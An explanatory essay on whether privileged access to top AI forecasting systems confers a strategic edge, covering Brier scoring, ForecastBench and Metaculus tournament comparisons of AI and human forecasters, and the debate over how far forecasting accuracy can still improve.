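# Unequal access to superior AI forecasting: does it give a strategic advantage?

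## What is a forecasting advantage, and who could hold one?

A forecasting advantage means having forecasts that are more accurate, faster or broader than those of rivals. Banks, armies and foreign ministries have long paid analysts and spies to get one. This advantage matters more now because language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, put probabilities on elections, wars and interest rates about as well as the best human forecasters do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that specialised AI systems equal or beat top humans on standard questions, while Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professionals finished ahead of the bots in a tournament, but by a statistically insignificant margin. Some of the strongest systems belong to trading firms and AI companies, which have no duty to share them. Would such an owner gain a modest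 edge over everyone else, or power that nobody could check?

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an outcome that will eventually be known, for example a 70% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Accuracy is easier to judge over many forecasts, and *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* separates it into calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means that the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration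 but no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

The Brier score measures both properties at once. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who claims no knowledge and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

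Under this rule, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Someone who states 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. If the existing information supports nothing firmer than 70%, nobody can expect to score better than 0.21 on that event. This is because of irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove with the information that exists. It limits how far ahead of a competent rival even a perfect forecaster could get.

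*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposed the Brier Index because squared probabilities are awkward to read. The index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70, the same score a person would get by giving 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't. The index is different from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right, since someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the correct side every time but score only 51.

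The index is the main measure on ForecastBench, a public test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs continuously. According to Epoch AI, the test draws its questions from prediction platforms and from databases of things like share prices and armed conflict. When Harford (2026) checked the leaderboard for *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Both scores are well above what guessing would achieve and far below a perfect score.

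### Superforecasters, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have been reliably more accurate than most other people's in scored tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford recounts that Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found that they barely beat chance. Tetlock's later work with Dan Gardner described a small group who did much better. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for the top level of human experts, or for the pooled forecasts of several. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander.

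A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. A trader who believes the probability is 75% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up, so the price combines what many traders know. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On June 27, Elon Musk announced a release just after July 4, and the implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. Anyone can see these prices for free, so a private forecast that only repeats them gives its owner no information that rivals can't also get.

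An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually by using search tools and following a set procedure. The program that carries out this procedure, called the scaffold, is needed because the model's training data end at a certain date and a single attempt at a forecast is unreliable.

Alur and colleagues, who work at the hedge fund Bridgewater, describe one scaffold in detail. Several copies of a model, or agents, receive the same question. Each agent searches the news, uses the results to write its next search, and eventually produces a probability and its reasoning. The probabilities differ, sometimes widely, because one agent missed an important article or started from the wrong base rate (how often events of that type happen). A supervisor agent reads all the reasoning, identifies the disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. Without these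 extra searches, a model that weighed the forecasts against each other and produced a final number did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

The scaffold's last step corrects for language models' tendency to hedge. When an event's true probability is 85%, they may produce a forecast of about 60%. The correction uses a formula called Platt scaling, which moves probabilities away from 50%. A simple version raises the odds to a power. With a power of two, 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, becomes 9 to 4, or about 69%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the whole system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1221 for OpenAI's o3, the best off-the-shelf model in the comparison. That is a gain of about two points on the Brier Index.

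An organisation can hold a forecasting advantage in speed and breadth even if its forecasts are no more accurate than a good human's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a trial on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A system from the startup FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources, charged $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A competing system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Nobody can score these answers before 2040, but at $8 a question, a million dollars would buy 125,000 forecasts, far more than any team of people could produce.

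### Four things that can be unequal

Two organisations may each own an AI forecaster and get very different value from it. They can differ in the model, the data it has access to, the computing power they use on each question, and their ability to act on the answer.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the startup Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on about 10,000 questions whose answers became known only after the model's knowledge cutoff. On unseen tournament questions, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models of the time. This scale, which differs from the Brier Index, gives 0 for always forecasting 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. A private training method can therefore improve the forecasts of a publicly available model. But Alexander estimates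 that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

The same experiment suggests that data may matter more than training. When Mantic trained the model without its research notes and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points and never scored as high as the untrained model that had them. This comparison removed the notes and tools together, so the difference can't be attributed to data alone, but Alur and colleagues tested search separately and also found a large effect. On prediction-market questions, with the market prices withheld, search improved a model's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. On a broader set of questions, the weaker of two commercial search services improved the score only about half as much as the stronger one.

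A company could buy all of that material. States also have private information, meaning what one party to a trade or negotiation knows and the other does not. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst, lists the familiar sources: recruited agents with access to foreign decision-making, satellite photographs of missile sites, and intercepted messages. A government with a mediocre model and a well-placed spy could easily out-forecast an AI lab on the question the spy knows about, but the spy would not help it with most others. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the US policy group SCSP, names scarce and inconsistent data as a main obstacle to AI forecasts of geopolitics, since the events are rare.

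More computing power lets a forecaster run a model more times. Alur and colleagues found that single runs were unstable and that combining many was essential to reach the top level. Some questions need far more runs than others. Alexander describes estimating what a policy would cause, as opposed to what tends to happen alongside it, by forecasting every combination of the relevant variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. If each branch cost the $8 that FutureSearch charged, one answer would cost about $8,200, a large expense for a small charity but not for a hedge fund. Spending more does not always help, however. In Wilson's tournament, a pool of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than a pool of the best ten.

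A forecasting advantage also depends on the ability to act. A forecast that a currency will fall is worth a great deal to a fund with capital and a trading desk, but very little to a student with the same forecast. States act through means such as troops, sanctions and alliances, which a forecast does not create. Sometimes power is what makes a forecast accurate. Harford cites the writer Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

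### Who could hold the advantage

AI labs control their models and can use a new one before any customer does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists entries from xAI and Google DeepMind among those that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

But a startup, Cassi AI, topped that table. Its system breaks a question into sub-questions, retrieves and filters recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse the reasoning before it produces a final number. Startups in this business mostly build on other companies' models, so they mainly own the scaffold and the data pipeline. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the big labs will copy these without much trouble.

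Bridgewater is the clearest example of a trading firm that could hold a forecasting advantage. It has a strong forecaster, its own collection of news data and plenty of capital to act on its forecasts. It also published its method, which a firm would presumably not do if the method gave it a decisive advantage. But it withheld the names of its search suppliers and has no obligation to publish the next version.

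There is much less public evidence about governments. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, had used AI to forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine for a US government client, but one correct forecast is little evidence of accuracy without a list of the forecasts that failed. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* describes CAST, a model that predicts political violence up to six months ahead. The Dutch foreign ministry uses CAST, but so do UN agencies, so the ministry doesn't have exclusive access. The British government created Cosmic Bazaar to improve its intelligence analysis, but it relied on human forecasters, 2,000 of them according to INFER (2023), a similar American programme.

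### From an edge to a decisive advantage

Most forecasting advantages are ordinary edges. A trader who pays 50 cents for contracts worth 55 makes 5 cents on each, on average, and may get rich by doing it thousands of times. The other traders lose money but are still free to do as they like. A decisive advantage, by contrast, is a lead large and lasting enough that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting its way.

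Better forecasts give their holder an advantage that rivals cannot counter only if four conditions hold at once. First, the forecasts must actually be more accurate than what rivals have, including the freely available market consensus. Second, the extra accuracy must change important decisions. A general who would reinforce the border whether the risk of attack was 20% or 30% gains nothing from learning which figure is correct. Third, the holder must have the means to act. Fourth, the advantage must stay secret for long enough to use it, even though rivals can hire away staff, rent a similar model, or infer the forecast from what its owner buys or where its owner moves troops.

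The argument fails if any one of these fails. Someone who gave each a 70% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all four hold at 0.7⁴, or about 24%. They are not really independent, since an actor rich enough to build the best forecaster probably also has money to act with and good security, and this raises the combined probability. Governments or donors could lower it by supplying accurate machine forecasts as a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and people cannot easily be excluded. That would narrow the gap in accuracy but not the inequality in money and armies.

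## How accurate are the best AI forecasters today?

A rival without a strong AI forecaster can still hire good human forecasters, so it matters how the two compare. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly compares AI systems with the best humans on ForecastBench, and the forecasting platform Metaculus does so in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In 2026 both found that the best AI systems had roughly caught up. Their results cover only systems that people chose to enter, so a lab or hedge fund may have a better one that appears on neither leaderboard.

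### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two types of questions, dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using regularly updated databases on subjects such as share prices and armed clashes. The market questions come from four forecasting platforms, Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as, in some ways, the better test of human-like skill. Language models can easily look up a lot of data and work out base rates, which helps on dataset questions, but market questions often need judgment about an event that has never happened before.

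Superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and in July the institute announced that several had probably matched them on the test as a whole. Cassi AI's system and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI systems to do so.

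The parity finding rests on a significance test. The institute assumed that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, then estimated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The figure was 41% for Cassi (p = 0.41), 16% and 15% for xAI's two entries, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually reject the assumption of equality only when this figure is below 5%, so none of the four systems was clearly worse than the superforecasters. But that doesn't prove they were equally good, because a slightly worse system could easily get a p-value of 0.14 on a test with too few questions to reveal the difference.

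On dataset questions alone, AI may already be ahead of superforecasters. The institute's preliminary leaderboard ranks a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The top three came from Torchcast, a company that combines models it trained itself with commercial ones.

Harford reports that ordinary people averaged 62.8 on the Brier Index and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61, while superforecasters and the best specialised systems both scored almost 69. Converted back to Brier scores, where lower is better, that is about 0.138 for ordinary people, 0.15 for the untuned models and 0.097 for the two leaders. So in autumn 2026, someone who put a question to an untuned model could expect a slightly worse forecast than an ordinary person's. The owner of one of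 the best specialised systems led that user by more than seven points, a larger gap than the one between superforecasters and ordinary people.

These index scores can only be compared with others from the same date. *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis from August 2026, found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months even though their forecasts and difficulty-adjusted score stayed the same. The index fell because the reference value that the institute uses to convert adjusted scores into the index changed.

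### The objection to the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity finding. It has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are about the test's design, and anyone can check them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while today's AI systems answer different questions. Warren Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute's confirmation that the two sets of questions do not overlap. A Brier score of 0.10 is excellent on hard questions but poor on easy ones, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was and adjust the scores. When humans and machines are a tenth of a point apart on the index, a small error in that adjustment can change which is ahead. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

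Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own forecasters work in teams, argue with each other and revise their forecasts. It cites a randomised trial from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the company, in which teams consistently beat individuals. The complaint is partly fair, but ForecastBench compares the AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast, which already gains from pooling many people's views and lacks only the gain from discussion and updating.

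The company also complains about the market questions. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate records contain most of what a forecaster needs to answer these, so Cassi's lead on market questions may partly reflect the same skill at looking things up that helps on dataset questions. Some of the accuracy may also come from copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than those prices.

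A new round of human forecasts would settle part of this argument. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote that it was still collecting the forecasts. Alexander's survey of the field in late November still cited the July result. Good Judgment argued in advance that the results of a repeat of the 2024 design would soon be out of date too. It wants a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen. Hatch says the company has invited the leading AI labs to a direct contest and that none had replied as of August.

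### Professionals against bots on the same questions

FutureEval avoids the problem of the old baseline because humans and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picked for their record on its platform, answered 99 of these. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

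Metaculus then compared a team of bots with a team of professionals. It chose the ten bots with the best scores on the other 198 questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through good luck on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question was 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome and p is the professional team's probability. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

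The bots' average score against the professionals was about −20 in the second quarter of 2025, and Wilson reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026. If the professionals give 60% to something that then happens, bots that gave it 49% score 100 × ln(0.49/0.60), or about −20, while bots that gave it 59.8% score about −0.26.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
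| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated here from p = 0.935) |

The bots made no visible progress toward matching the professionals through the first four seasons, then closed nearly the whole gap within a year. The summer p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart in about 94% of such tournaments. The interval is still fairly wide, since the true difference could be equivalent to the bots giving anywhere from about 56% to about 64% when the professionals give 60%.

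An average also doesn't show how often each side won or by how much. In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals also remained stronger as individuals. On a combined leaderboard, they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six of the top ten, including the top four, in summer.

In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led in every season "by a large margin". The 2026 results, published in September and December, ended that run. Hatch also points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, but Good Judgment has not published a contest in which its own teams beat today's best bots on shared questions. It mentions only a small sample of client work in which language models did not equal its superforecasters. Robert de Neufville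 (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the humans in these contests may also have some help from it.

The bots' results also suggest how much each kind of inequality matters. In spring, seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, and the top ten bots scored too closely for Metaculus to say which was best, so money for a research team was evidently not essential. Access to a particular search service did not seem to matter much either. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model and different search arrangements, and the differences in their scores could have been noise, although Bridgewater's researchers had earlier found a large gap between two search suppliers. Computing power did seem to help. Metaculus entered eight models twice, once at a standard setting and once with more reasoning,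 and the version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256, or somewhat higher because all the bots faced the same questions.

The scaffold around the model has also become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that just ran one Metaculus prompt on OpenAI's o3 came second of 96. In spring 2026, the best single-prompt bot of this kind came 18th of 173.

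Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open competition in which humans and bots compete on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans finished first and second, and the startup Preseen's AI finished third. On August 20, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander cited the cup as evidence that AI had caught up. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has an interest opposite to Good Judgment's, compares these cups to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that bots and humans are equal. But he has changed his mind since writing, a year earlier, that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

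His explanation is that people often substitute judgment for analysis that would take too long, while an AI forecaster can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He also says that bots can't open some web pages that people can, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that another forecaster would make.

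### Where accuracy falls off

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions about whether something will happen, and most of it concerns events no more than a few months away. FutureEval's spring questions, for instance, had all resolved by the end of May. Hatch expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable. But he thinks nobody has properly tested them against superforecasters on geopolitics, emerging technology or strategic risk, where data are sparse. Governments would most want an advantage in these areas.

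They would also want answers to conditional questions, such as whether a rival will negotiate if they impose a blockade. About a year before Alexander's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but expected it to improve gradually. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts, though no one has yet shown how accurate these forecasts are.

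Accuracy is hard to measure partly because conditional forecasts are slow to score. Nobody learns whether a forecast about the effects of a blockade was accurate if the blockade never happens. If conditions come true 20% of the time, a tester needs 500 questions to score 100 forecasts.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the person who acts on it. In a hypothetical set of 100 international crises, 50 are severe and 50 are mild. War follows half of the severe crises and a tenth of the mild ones, with or without sanctions. But governments impose sanctions in 40 of the severe crises and only 10 of the mild ones. War then follows 21 of the 50 crises with sanctions (20 severe and 1 mild), or 42%, and 9 of the 50 without (5 severe and 4 mild), or 18%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who knew only whether there were sanctions would put the risk of war at 42% with them and 18% without.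 A minister might wrongly conclude that sanctions more than double the risk, when governments just impose them more often in crises that were already dangerous.

The remedy is to compare crises of similar severity. Among severe crises, the risk is 50% with or without sanctions. Forecasting every combination of the relevant variables applies the same idea, but it works only if the forecaster has thought of the right variables and can find out their values. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

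Researchers can't rerun a real crisis without the sanctions to see what difference they made. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore turned to Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to measure its effect, then check AI forecasts of that effect against the results. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions should differ between the two. The drop may be larger in the real world, because a game has fixed rules that a model can learn, while a forecaster in a real crisis may not know which causes are at work.

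The other weak area is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, according to Alexander. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that, before the end of the year, AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A 5% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.9025, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

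One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A long series of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance, though some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem. The misses are also correlated, because forecasts about mathematics, coding and AI revenue all depend on how fast the models improve. Anyone who gets that wrong will get many questions wrong together. This gives AI labs an advantage over governments and investors that has little to do with forecasting skill, because labs can test their unreleased models, whose abilities everyone else has to guess.

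## How much better than today's best could forecasts become?

If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict, a lab or government with a far stronger AI would gain little accuracy over a rival that hired good forecasters. That limit is hard to measure because a forecaster's score doesn't separate mistakes from irreducible uncertainty. A team with a Brier score of 0.12 may have done as well as anyone could, or a better forecaster might have scored 0.06 on the same questions.

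### The case that little room is left

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. More data can remove some uncertainty. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements were imprecise, and further measurements settled the question. But further observation probably won't settle an analyst's 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade, because that figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think geopolitics contains a lot of this unavoidable uncertainty. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans work in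 teams and have simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the prediction further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). In chess, a computer gains a decisive advantage by calculating much faster than a person. They don't think faster calculation gives such an advantage in forecasting, where they think a trained team with fairly simple software can get almost everything out of the available data. They added that the limit can change, since better polls, for example, make elections easier to forecast.

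*AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet that standard by beating superforecasters who had no AI help, or by getting a lower Brier score than a platform like Metaculus or Polymarket on representative questions. Critics expected the prediction to fail quickly. In public tests from the summer of 2026, the best bots matched professionals but did not beat them, and in August *The Copier Line* found no ForecastBench entrant that demonstrably beat market prices.

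Parity between AI and human forecasters is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but also with the view that AI is still improving and will surpass humans. Even if AI later took the lead, that might not show which view is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would be meaningful. They conceded that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

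### What football betting suggests

Daniel Reeves reached a similar view from an older study. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and simple models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. The simplest football model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game. The better win-loss model started at 58% and added half of the home team's win rate minus the visitor's, each measured over the team's last 16 games. If a home team with 12 wins met a visitor with 8, the model gave the home team a chance of 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%.

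The researchers measured root mean squared error, which for yes-or-no forecasts is the square root of the Brier score. They also measured how far each method's predictions were from the final difference between the two teams' scores.

| Method | Error in probability | Brier score | Error in final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 58% for the home team | 0.49 | 0.24 | 14.5 points |
| Win-loss model | 0.47 | 0.22 | 13.7 points |
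| Betting markets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 13.3 points |

Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, and could consider injuries, tactics and anything else they thought relevant. Yet the betting markets' error in predicting the final margin was only 3% smaller than that of a model that used little more than the teams' recent records. The average prediction of fans in an online contest had an error within 1% of the markets'.

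In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), Reeves concludes that most events are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things but only slightly superhuman at forecasting. In a footnote, he limits this prediction to the next couple of years and allows that it may not hold for a true superintelligence, so rivals can't rely on it for the AI systems that would worry them most.

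### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026). He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

He first questions whether 3% is small. Switching from the home-team rule to the win-loss model reduced the error by 0.8 points on the scoreboard (Alexander mistakenly calls them percentage points), and switching from that to a market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's improvement was thus half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

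He also points out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to spread talent evenly and keep games unpredictable, because people wouldn't watch if the winner were always obvious. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The markets' errors in these games were 13.0 and 13.2 points, against 13.5 for the win-loss model, so the gap stayed small even when the teams were unequal.

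Nobody evens out the competition between films, yet Alexander reports that markets beat a simple model of box office revenue by only 6%. He replies that the model was hard to beat because it included the number of screens showing each film and the amount of Google search traffic about it, which is enough to tell a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film. That is fair, but it also supports Reeves's point that a few obvious facts can provide most of the available accuracy.

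Alexander's best evidence comes from geopolitics. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, professionals scored 0.13 better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Football markets scored only 0.04 better, so the professionals' improvement was about three times what the football result would suggest was possible. Alexander thinks the difference comes from easy geopolitical questions. The worst football team may still beat the best team 10% of the time, but anyone can be at least 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

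This shows that the limit for football doesn't apply to geopolitics, but the professionals may already have removed all the uncertainty that anyone could. The 0.13 may also exaggerate their skill, since always saying 50% is a poor strategy when most of the events are unlikely. Suppose 14% of the events on a list happen. Someone with no idea which ones will happen can say 14% every time and score 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always saying 50%.

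### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander then estimates how good the best possible AI forecaster could be. He uses Metaculus's skill scale, where GPT-4o scores 0, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. He puts the best current AI forecasters at about 30, professionals at 35 and a perfect forecaster at 100.

His lowest estimate assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study. He converts this into a score of 56. His middle estimate is 65, which assumes that AI will score 15 points higher than Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters. Samotsvety's published record suggests a score of about 50, which is 15 points above the professionals.

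The highest estimate, about 85, is Alexander's, and he bases it on an analogy with chess. The best chess programs can beat top humans despite a handicap of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he says is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes AI could improve on top forecasters by three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

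To show what these scores mean, Alexander estimates the average probability that each AI would give to events that a market prices at 50% and that do happen. The last two columns below, which are not Alexander's, assume that the AI is calibrated and that half of all events priced at 50% happen.

| Basis of the estimate | Skill score | Average probability for events that happen | Brier score (market: 0.25) | Typical forecasts |
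|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 | 36% or 64% |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.22 | 33% or 67% |
| Chess programs against humans | 85 | 62% | 0.19 | 26% or 74% |

An AI can average only 54% on the events that happen and still disagree substantially with a market that gives every event 50%. Suppose the AI gives 64% to half of these events and 36% to the other half, and is calibrated. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first half and 36% from the second, so the average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54. An AI that matched even Alexander's lowest estimate could therefore typically disagree with the market by 14 percentage points and be right to do so.

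The estimates are shaky. Alexander says that some of the reference scores are guesses and that he relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from a page he calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. Using 40 shrinks the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, which lowers the middle estimate from 65 to 45 and the chess estimate from 85 to about 55. Most of the room for improvement in these two estimates therefore depends on Samotsvety's uncertain score.

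The lowest estimate, 56, also looks too high for the assumption behind it. The professionals' Brier score is 0.12, which is 0.13 better than 0.25. Reducing their root mean squared error by 3 to 6% would lower it to between 0.113 and 0.106. If the skill scale is linear from 35 at a Brier score of 0.12 to 100 at zero, this improvement adds about 4 to 8 points, which gives a limit of 39 to 43. Alexander doesn't show how he got 56. The scale isn't quite linear, but he says that most of the distortion is at skill scores below zero.

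The chess comparison has a different problem. Chess has no chance events or hidden information, so only the players' ability keeps them from perfect play. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting has other limits. Alexander addresses the objection that chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times, but that objection concerns how easily AI can approach the limit, not how far away the limit is.

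All three estimates assume that the next improvement will resemble some earlier one, and none measures irreducible uncertainty. The direct evidence supports the weaker conclusion that there is at least some room for improvement. Alur and colleagues found that combining their AI's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the prices had not captured everything a forecaster could know.

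In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated that AI was improving by 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, AI would go from 30 to about 52 in two years, so a plateau near the professionals' 35 should be obvious by then. If the trend continued, AI would reach 56 in about two and a half years and 85 in about five. It would take longer to learn whether Reeves's "slightly superhuman" or one of Alexander's estimates is closer to the truth.

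### Why the limit depends on the question

A better forecaster can gain a lot only if today's forecasters are unsure of the answer and there is evidence that points to it. Nobody can improve much on a forecast of 1% that the United States will bomb Canada, because the answer is already nearly certain. An even football match is also hard to predict much better, because chance decides so much of the result. There is more to gain when, for example, a government has secretly decided to invade a neighbour, because its orders for fuel and medical supplies may reveal the decision to someone who can piece them together. There is less evidence to find if its leaders haven't made up their minds.

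How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. Reeves compares most events to next month's weather, but tomorrow's weather is much easier to predict because small disturbances have less time to grow. The same is probably true of many political crises. Alexander thinks some long-range questions could be exceptions. He suggests that a genius who really understood both AI and economics might know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, since the answer also depends on future laws and possibly future wars.

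Governments most want forecasts about unfamiliar crises, where data is scarce. With so little data, human forecasters may make many avoidable mistakes, which would leave AI plenty of room to do better. It's also possible that the information needed for a better forecast doesn't exist. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* found routine questions on ForecastBench, such as the price of a commodity on a given date. Accuracy on those questions can't show which possibility is true for unfamiliar crises.

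### Questions that nobody has asked

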